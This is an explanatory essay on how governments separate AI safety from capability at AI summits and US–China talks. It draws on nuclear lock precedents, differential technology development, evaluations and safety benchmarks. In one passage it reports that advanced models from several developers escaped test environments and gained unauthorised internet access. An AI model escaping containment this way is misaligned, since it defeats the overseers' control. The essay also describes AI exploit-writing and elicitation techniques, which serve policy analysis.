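# How governments separate AI safety from AI capability at summits, and why the line is contested

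## What is being separated, and at which meetings

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international meetings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the governments that attend, notably the United States and China, are also competing to build the strongest AI systems. The officials who prepare the meetings therefore tend to separate safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI, from capability, meaning whatever makes AI systems stronger. Many governments will discuss safety even with a rival, but governments prefer to keep capability at home or among allies.

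A summit in Washington in September 2026 followed this pattern. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an incident channel through which their governments can alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

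A shipment of advanced chips clearly concerns capability, and a promise to warn the other side after an accident clearly concerns safety. Knowledge of what AI models can do is much harder to classify, because people need it both to build stronger models and to judge how dangerous existing ones are.

### Capability, and how it travels

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines a model's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how competently it can perform them in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model can fail a task with little computing power and pass it with more. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, so its glossary is probably the closest thing governments have to a shared vocabulary.

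Governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models that qualify change as developers release new ones. In *Frontier AI*, its paper for the first summit in 2023, the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples. The 2023 versions of those models are now far from the frontier.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its hacking tests.

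A developer can also transfer capability from one model to another without the first model's weights. In distillation, the developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and needs access only to those outputs.

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The best-known controls for AI cover the chips that developers use to train and run models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the US controls on semiconductors as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI.

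The main tool of government safety bodies is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations measure capability directly.

### What "safety" and "security" mean

Before the 2023 summit, the UK government acknowledged in its introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that AI safety had no universally agreed definition. It suggested defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one person to the whole world. That covers nearly everything that could go wrong with AI, so anyone who writes a summit agenda has to choose which harms to cover.

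Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use is the use of AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from wide adoption and include upheaval in the labour market and the erosion of people's ability to make their own decisions. The boundaries have shifted even within this series of reports. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition dropped to concentrate on risks at the frontier.

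How hard it is to separate safety from capability depends on what a government means by safety. A government can discuss bias in hiring software without revealing much about its strongest models. That is harder with loss of control or a model's help with biological weapons, because those dangers depend on how capable the model is. These are also the harms governments most often mean by frontier AI safety.

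The word "security" complicates the distinction further because it has several meanings. In the technical sense that Bengio and colleagues use, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it can withstand interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the underlying model's source code. Governments also use "security" to mean national security, and sometimes for much of what others call safety. The UK launched its testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and describes its work as "AI safety and security research". The international network of such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. AISI called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science when reporting on its July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

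American officials now often write "super intelligence" or "SI" where others write "AI". They use the term for the technology in general, not only for systems that surpass human beings.

### The parts of a summit agenda

Officials settle a good deal before a summit opens. The first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, is a convenient example because the government published much of the paperwork.

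The official scope of the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit covered two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, from frontier AI and a few specialised systems that might have dangerous capabilities. One of the summit's five objectives was to find areas for joint safety research, "including evaluating model capabilities", so the scope included capability from the beginning.

The summit's discussions did not keep entirely to its stated scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* programme (2023) listed eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what companies, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. One of the risk sessions dealt with unpredictable leaps in capability. Another covered election disruption, bias and inequality, although according to the scope paper, wider social harms were best addressed through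 existing international and domestic processes. Perhaps this session was a concession to governments and campaigners concerned about those subjects.

The guest list was limited to about 100 participants and changed between the two days. On the second day the Prime Minister met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the Technology Secretary met her international counterparts.

A declaration records what the governments agreed. The countries at Bletchley endorsed theirs on the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). When only two countries meet, each may publish its own account instead, and these accounts can lack detail. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Neither government had said what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply,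 according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Follow-up bodies and working groups continue after a summit ends. Bletchley's most concrete result was of this kind. The UK launched its AI safety institute, and at the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of similar institutes, as Brookings recounted in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024).

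Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration. In coordination, governments acknowledge common views or pursue common goals separately; the paper's example is the ministerial statement from Seoul. In collaboration, governments work together, as when the US and UK institutes jointly tested a model. Coordination exposes little, but in a joint test, staff from both sides may see methods, results and sometimes the model itself. Governments therefore have more reason to worry about capability there than when drafting a declaration.

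### Separating by topic, by participant and by channel

Officials have three main ways to keep safety and capability apart, and they often combine them.

Governments can separate safety from capability by limiting the topics a meeting may discuss. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to resume official talks on AI governance but did not discuss chip export controls, MLex reported in *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Not every such omission is a deliberate attempt to separate safety from capability. MLex attributed this one partly to China's push for self-sufficiency, which had made relief from the controls less urgent.

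Governments can separate safety from capability by deciding who joins which session. China attended the Bletchley summit, but on the second day a smaller group met without it to discuss testing new models for national security and other risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments in that session planned to exchange skilled staff, develop shared testing methods and share evaluation results where they could do so securely. The United States and its partners therefore began the detailed work of measuring AI's dangers without China, which had taken part only in the general discussion of them.

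Separation by channel means giving different matters to different ministries or forums. The UK did this in 2023 when it pointed to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Council of Europe for dealing with wider harms. The United Nations has a broader forum, where safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes on the agenda in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

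Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the public face of the American side of the AI dialogue with China. On 10 November 2026 he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department, meanwhile, keeps the main list of export-controlled goods.

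The two channels overlap more than they appear to. The Treasury had helped draft new technology curbs on China only days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff noted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Separating the topics by channel achieves little if the same officials run both channels, though it may still help the two sides keep talking about safety while they argue over chips elsewhere.

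### A plain case: the power grid

Suppose two rival governments agree to discuss only whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid. Answering that question, which seems purely about safety, requires finding out how good the model is at hacking.

AISI has tried to measure something close to this by building two practice targets, which it calls cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The industrial one simulates the sort of control technology found in power plants and factories, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the first published tests, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack but failed the industrial one. A newer version of the same model then became the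 first to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The finding is limited because the ranges imitate small networks without defenders and the attacker starts with access. AISI cautioned that the results don't show how a model would fare against a real, defended system. Officials would still want to see this kind of evidence.

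If officials show a rival only the test score, they warn it of a danger but also reveal how strong the best American models are. Details of the test reveal more, because the rival could use the same elicitation techniques (ways of finding a model's best performance) to get more out of its own models. AISI, for example, let models use up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in an attempt, and found that performance would probably keep rising beyond that. If officials withhold both the score and the method, the rival has only their word that a danger exists.

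The same problem appears when governments test a rival's models. In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it trailed the leading closed American models. That result can be used both to assess the risk of cyberattacks and to judge who is ahead.

Separating safety from capability by topic therefore helps little with the power grid, because the topic to be discussed is itself the dangerous skill. Officials could share the details only with allies, but other countries whose grids may be vulnerable would then learn less about the threat. They could also leave the matter to technical institutes, but the staff there would still need instructions on how much to reveal.

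### The meetings that matter

The period includes two series of meetings, large international summits and talks between the United States and China. The summits' official theme moved from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in Delhi. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping, and officials from the two countries held their own dialogue in 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met separately at Evian. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) gives the exact dates of the Beijing meeting.

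- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park:** the first AI Safety Summit, with China present.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** the first dedicated US–China government dialogue on AI.
- **May 2024, Seoul:** the follow-up to Bletchley, which most countries attended at ministerial level.
- **February 2025, Paris:** the AI Action Summit.
- **February 2026, Delhi:** the AI Impact Summit.
- **14–15 May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi; agreement to resume official talks on AI.
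- **June 2026, Evian:** the G7 leaders' summit, with France as host.
- **September 2026, Washington:** Trump and Xi; agreement on an incident channel.
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders; a promise of "joint guardrails".

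## Why share safety work with a rival and keep capabilities back

The usual case for sharing safety work with a rival rests on self-interest, so a government can accept it without trusting the rival or wishing it well. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the harm that AI can do crosses borders.
2. An accident with a rival's AI system can therefore hurt people in other countries.
3. Safety methods make such accidents less likely, whoever uses them.
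4. Capabilities bring military and economic advantage to whoever holds them.
5. A government should therefore share safety methods with its rival and guard its capabilities.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a government can share a safety method without sharing much capability. This is true of only some methods.

Harm from AI could cross borders. The research organisation RAND gives three examples in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025): the spread of dangerous biotechnology, failures of autonomous military systems that set off a crisis, and large accidents with AI systems on which the world economy depends.

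Military AI failures carry an extra danger because the affected country may mistake an accident for an attack. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. An autonomous system could launch such an attack without its government's orders if it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under an intruder's control.

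So far, the evidence for such dangers is mostly scenarios. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that their advanced models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised internet access. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, treats the significance of these incidents as ambiguous because they did no large-scale damage. The incidents suggest that even well-funded developers can lose control of a test, but they were far less serious than the cross-border disaster the argument is about.

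The advantages of capability are easier to see. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses from intelligence analysis and targeting to routine office work. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Both governments evidently think they would lose something if the other pulled ahead.

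Even people who favour sharing attach conditions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. They think one state could share it with another if doing so lowered overall global risk and revealed no sensitive commercial or security information.

### Differential technology development

The policy draws on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called differential technological development. Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable, and a single failure of a ban is irreversible if the technology is destructive enough. He thought governments have more influence over when technologies arrive, so they should try to slow down dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially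 those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, they should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as they can.

One passage in Bostrom's paper comes close to the reasoning behind today's export controls. Bostrom writes that developments that help attack and defence equally do not improve security in general, but are welcome when responsible countries make them, because they increase those countries' superiority over potential enemies. But shortly afterwards he recommends gradually moving away from security through unilateral strength and towards an international system that can prevent arms races. Both defenders of export controls and critics of the AI race can therefore find support in the paper.

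Twenty years later Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, in *Differential technology development* (2022). They took climate policy as their model, since low-emission technologies reduce the damage that other technologies do. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), has a new name for the principle and allows for halting a dangerous technology as well as delaying it. The protective technologies fall into three groups:

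- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology alone and reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine does this for a pathogen.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

These differences affect the case for sharing with a rival. A government can develop defences and substitutes at home, for example by protecting its own power grid against AI-assisted hacking without telling anyone how. But a method that makes the rival's AI systems less accident-prone is no use until the rival has it. The argument for sharing therefore applies mainly to safety technologies in this narrow sense, and it weakens wherever a country can defend itself well enough alone.

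Differential technology development also only partly supports the policy, because it concerns when a technology arrives, while governments that guard their capabilities are mostly deciding who gets it. If the United States keeps its best models from China and builds stronger ones as fast as it can, it may well keep its lead, but safety research gains no extra time to catch up. The idea therefore supports sharing safety methods fairly directly, but supports guarding capabilities only where this delays a dangerous system.

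Anders Sandberg co-wrote the 2022 paper, and his chapter of the same name, *Differential Technology Development*, describes when the approach works. The protective technology should act directly on the problem, and people should be able to agree on whether it has helped. The approach is less likely to succeed with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and it fails where the parties see one side's gain as the other's loss.

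AI looks unpromising on both counts, because it is a general-purpose technology and two great powers believe they are racing to develop it. Sandberg still considers it a clear case for the approach, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Sandberg also sees a practical advantage in protective research, which can go ahead as long as one capable funder sees the point of it. A single government could fund a safety method and publish it without a summit.

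Officials have to recognise which research is protective, and they can get this badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop the work's publication. American engineers translated Ufimtsev's book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

### Permissive action links

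People who want to share AI safety methods with China often cite the permissive action link, or PAL. A PAL is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The earliest PALs were little more than locks on a weapon's control and firing systems. More recent ones encrypt settings that the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some disable the weapon if an intruder defeats its other protections.

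In the early 1960s the United States gave its main enemy, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Soviet weapons were aimed at American cities, but a rogue Soviet officer or a stolen warhead could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues say the transfer succeeded because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. A lock also adds nothing to a bomb's range or explosive power, which makes the transfer a clear example of sharing safety without capability.

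Even so, a country that has the lock may not use it properly. Sandberg notes that the American armed forces resented PALs, were slow for many years to follow their own government's orders to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If the United States had this much trouble with its own military, it could hardly have been sure what the Soviet military did with the designs. Anyone who shares an AI safety method with a rival will be similarly unsure whether the rival uses it properly.

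In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether transfers of nuclear safety technology worked or stalled depended largely on how complicated the technology was. One government can explain a basic lock to another in general terms. Advanced safety devices depend much more on the weapon's design, so experts from the two countries have to work together closely to pass on practical know-how while holding back sensitive details. That takes trust, which experts build through earlier contact.

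China and Pakistan are the cases where sharing stalled. According to RAND, circumstances tended to favour sharing in both, but the lack of earlier engagement hindered it. American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall risk. There are few cases to go on, and either obstacle might be enough to explain Pakistan's, so the importance of expert ties seems plausible but hardly certain.

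RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know each other now, even if they only attend the same meetings and restate what they already agree on. Otherwise, those relationships may not exist when a government decides it needs them.

Such relationships also have to be maintained. About ten years ago China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. Chinese and American specialists still met there in July 2026 for a Track II dialogue, an unofficial talk between experts. Such talks keep people in touch, but the participants have no authority to hand over anything sensitive.

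Two other precedents involved sharing measurements. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped advance arms control agreements. The Open Skies Treaty, which came just after the Cold War, let its members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the observed country could insist on supplying the aircraft, or it could inspect the visitors' aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors and that they recorded no more detail than agreed. These rules kept the visitors from learning much more than the treaty allowed. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even a carefully limited exchange may not survive a worsening relationship.

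### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

An engineer can explain the lock on a nuclear weapon without describing the bomb, because the lock is a separate part. AI safety methods are often part of the training that makes a model useful, so they are much harder to explain without revealing how that training works.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, notes that an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make the decisions about releasing AI models. It also quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. A government that wants to share safety methods and guard capabilities may therefore not own the methods it wants to share, and a company can give away a capability the government wanted to guard, for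 instance by publishing a model's weights.

Nuclear material is also far easier for governments to track than the ingredients of AI, and nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is spreading into almost every industry. The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika republished makes both points and warns that the comparison overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still disputed.

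Cold War confidence-building measures, a more modest precedent, may be the better guide to the US–China talks of 2026. War on the Rocks compares the AI dialogue and incident channel with these measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Such steps don't change the balance of AI power, and they include no way to enforce or verify them. But a government risks less by telling its rival about an accident than by sharing a safety method, because it can report the accident without explaining how to prevent the next one.

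### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's AI systems have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident over some period. The accident would do 100 units of harm, half to the rival and, for simplicity, half to a country that is deciding whether to share a safety method. The method would cut the risk to 7%.

The deciding country can expect 5 units of harm (10% of 50) if it doesn't share and 3.5 units (7% of 50) if it does. Sharing therefore reduces its expected harm by 1.5 units, which it has to weigh against whatever part of its technological lead it gives up.

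Now suppose the rival, reassured by the safer systems, uses them 50% more, and the risk grows in proportion. It rises from 7% to 10.5%, which cancels the safety gain.

| Case | Rival's accident risk | Expected harm to the sharer | Change from not sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10% | 5 units | – |
| Sharing, same use | 7% | 3.5 units | 1.5 units better |
| Sharing, use up by half | 10.5% | 5.25 units | 0.25 units worse |

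On these assumptions, and ignoring the lost lead, sharing benefits the sharer only if the rival's use grows by less than about 43%. If the sharer values the lost lead at 1 unit, that limit falls to about 14%.

The sharer's gain is small compared with the harm at stake. A method that removes nearly a third of the risk is worth only 1.5 units to the sharer, and a fairly minor loss of lead could outweigh that. The rival also gains 1.5 units at home, but a self-interested sharer has no reason to count them. A government that considers only its own losses will therefore share less than is best for the two countries together.

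The result also depends heavily on how bad the accident could be. If the accident would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the gain from sharing rises to 15 units, while the value of the lead may barely change. Someone who expects AI accidents to resemble industrial accidents can reasonably oppose a transfer that someone who fears a global catastrophe would support, even if they agree about everything else. Different expectations about the severity of accidents probably explain a good deal of the disagreement over sharing.

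Real officials don't know any of these quantities. The lead is especially hard to value because there is no natural unit for comparing it with the harm from an accident.

### Objections and replies

RAND points out that sharing a safety method could make China a more formidable competitor, because an army is more likely to use AI that it can trust and control. One reply is that China's researchers are highly skilled and will eventually discover most of what American researchers know, even without help. RAND sees some truth in this but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster.

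The reply also implies that sharing has less benefit. If Chinese researchers would have found the safety method within months anyway, sharing it has less of a downside but also lowers risk for only a few months.

A government benefits from some kinds of reliability even in a rival's armed forces. The United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons that would not go off without orders, but presumably less reason to want Soviet missiles that hit their targets more often. These two kinds of reliability may be harder to separate in AI, because an improvement in following instructions could make a system both less prone to accidents and more effective.

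RAND also raises the worry about faster use, which undid the gain in the invented example. "Seatbelts and brakes" for AI could lead Chinese organisations to use it faster and more dangerously. The armed forces might, for instance, adopt systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, and so end up in a crisis by accident. American policymakers had the same fear about Pakistan.

How much shared safety methods would increase a rival's use of AI depends on what is holding the rival back now. If Chinese organisations are waiting until their systems are safe enough, better safety methods will let them deploy. If competition already pushes them to deploy whatever they have, the methods will reduce the risk without adding much use. Outsiders can only guess which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between a bank and an army. A government that shares safety work could also favour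 methods that find faults over methods that fix them, since a test that shows a system is unfit gives its owner a reason to wait.

Another objection is that a rival government could use safety methods to censor the AI systems its people use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that get better ratings. The technique works whatever the raters prefer. RAND notes that it can make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

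The objection comes too late for RLHF, because researchers published the method years ago and developers everywhere use it, including in China, but it still applies to new methods of control. A calculation like the one above doesn't answer the objection, because it includes accidents that reach the sharer but not what a government does to its own citizens. A sharing government would have to decide separately how much it cares about that.

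To avoid these problems, RAND prefers non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risks or report incidents. Conversations about these are less likely to leak technical insights, although they too might encourage faster use of AI. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, when RAND was writing, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. But RAND's approach leaves out technical methods, which might reduce the risk most.

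Critics also object to withholding capabilities. A country cut off from advanced chips and models may conclude that its security depends on catching up. If it then hurries and neglects safety, accidents become more likely, and one ministry's restrictions could undo the risk reduction from another's safety work. In the invented example, the shared method's benefit would disappear if haste pushed the rival's risk from 7% back to 10%.

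Defenders of keeping capabilities back reply that the rival would race anyway, and that giving it stronger systems would put dangerous capabilities in more hands. They also argue that a country can slow down and be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. American officials make the related claim that they can talk to China because the United States is ahead.

The Cold War offers evidence for both sides of this debate. The United States shared its nuclear weapon locks in the middle of an arms race, which shows that rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete over weapons. But sharing the locks did not stop the arms race, and both arsenals kept growing for years afterwards. The argument that a lead leaves room for caution depends on the leader's willingness to give up some of that lead to be cautious.

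## Where safety research also makes AI more capable

Safety research sometimes makes AI systems more capable as well, and researchers disagree about how common this is.

Research that raises a model's score on a safety measure may make the model safer without making it smarter, or it may also improve general capabilities, such as reasoning on typical problems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls that improvement a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider it bad in itself. A smarter model may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so the effect on overall safety is unclear.

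An official dealing with a rival has the simpler worry that the rival will gain the extra capability too. How this happens varies a good deal with the kind of safety work.

### Training on human feedback

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word in text, much of it from the internet. Because it was trained to predict text, it did not always do what a user asked. It might answer a question with a list of similar questions, because questions often appear in lists online.

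*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tried to make GPT-3 act on its users' intentions, using the feedback technique (RLHF) that RAND worried could also serve censorship. The training went roughly like this:

1. People wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model produced several responses to the same request, and people marked which they preferred.
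3. The developers trained a second model to predict those preferences.
4. They then trained the original model to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

People who compared the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT with those of GPT-3 found InstructGPT's more appropriate, and it followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. Safety researchers want this because a model that ignores instructions is hard to control, but paying customers want it too. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later in 2022.

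The training can also reward competence directly. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences about summaries, answers and computer code partly rewards intelligence. They suggest training on more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship, which would probably do less to make models smarter.

It is debatable whether InstructGPT could do anything that GPT-3 couldn't. GPT-3 presumably had most of the relevant knowledge already, and training on human feedback made that knowledge easier to use. This matters little to a government guarding its lead, because a rival benefits from a usable model whether its knowledge came from the original training or the feedback.

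### Elicitation

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon has to look for the model's best performance. If the evaluator prompts the model poorly, it may seem harmless until a more persistent user gets a dangerous answer. But a technique that brings out a model's best performance in a test usually works outside the test too.

The simplest example comes from research unrelated to safety. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each of a model's answers made it do much better on a range of arithmetic and reasoning tests, without retraining or worked examples.

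An evaluator might find a similar phrase while testing a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. The evaluator would learn that the model is more dangerous than it first seemed, but anyone who heard about the phrase could also use it to get better answers about chemistry, and perhaps mathematics. A developer could then improve the model itself by training it on those answers, so that it reasoned step by step without the phrase.

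Some elicitation techniques reveal less than this. Letting a model work for longer, for example, mostly just takes more money, and a rival could easily guess that it might help. But when researchers find that a model keeps improving at very large budgets, developers learn where extra money would be well spent.

### Finding security flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations to secure the world's most critical software. The project used Claude Mythos Preview, the model AISI tested on its simulated attacks, so that defenders could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them.

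Defenders and attackers both start by searching software for a flaw and checking whether anyone could really use it. The most convincing way to check is to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The defender then writes a fix, distributes it and waits for people to install it, while the attacker combines exploits into a complete attack.

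Mythos Preview could also do the attacker's part. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biggest concern in its internal tests was the model's ability to turn flaws into working components and join them into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it generally.

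Defenders are also slow to repair flaws after a model finds them. In tests, Anthropic's Mythos model found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, and 99% of them were still unrepaired when Scientific American published *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Whether such a model makes software safer therefore depends heavily on who has it first and for how long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about dual-use capabilities in general, arguing that what matters is whether defenders can use them before harmful uses spread.

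A developer would also struggle to remove the hacking skill and keep the rest. Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with the model, describes a striking leap over its predecessor on many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), including a score 31 percentage points higher on a mathematical olympiad. Scientific American traces the model's strength in hacking to its skill at programming, which is also what most customers pay for. Anthropic separated defensive from offensive use by choosing who could use the model, and governments later set their own limits on access.

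### Measuring the overlap

These cases show that safety and capability can overlap, but not how often. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap across many safety benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They suspected that many safety scores would rise whenever a developer trained a bigger model, even if no one had worked on safety.

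They needed a single measure of general capability, which they built from the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They first put every benchmark on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 results along which the models differ most. If a model's rescaled results are b₁ to b₁₂ and the weights are w₁ to w₁₂, its capability score is

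w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂.

This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark generally did well on the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is easy to work out by hand. The table below ranks five invented models from 1 to 5 on capability and on two invented safety tests. The first step for each test is to square the difference between each model's capability rank and its safety rank.

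| Capability rank | Rank on test A | Squared difference | Rank on test B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **26** |

With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × total ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). For five models, the divisor is 5 × 24 = 120. Test A has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so its ranking nearly matches the capability ranking. Test B has a correlation of 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, so the more capable models tend to do slightly worse on it.

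Five models are too few to conclude much from a result like test B's. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 41 give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, so a test that ranked the models at random would get a correlation that low about a third of the time. Only 5 of the orders give 0.9 or more.

### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. In the selection below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

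| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving responses that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
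| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than the capability benchmarks typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 0.4 as low.

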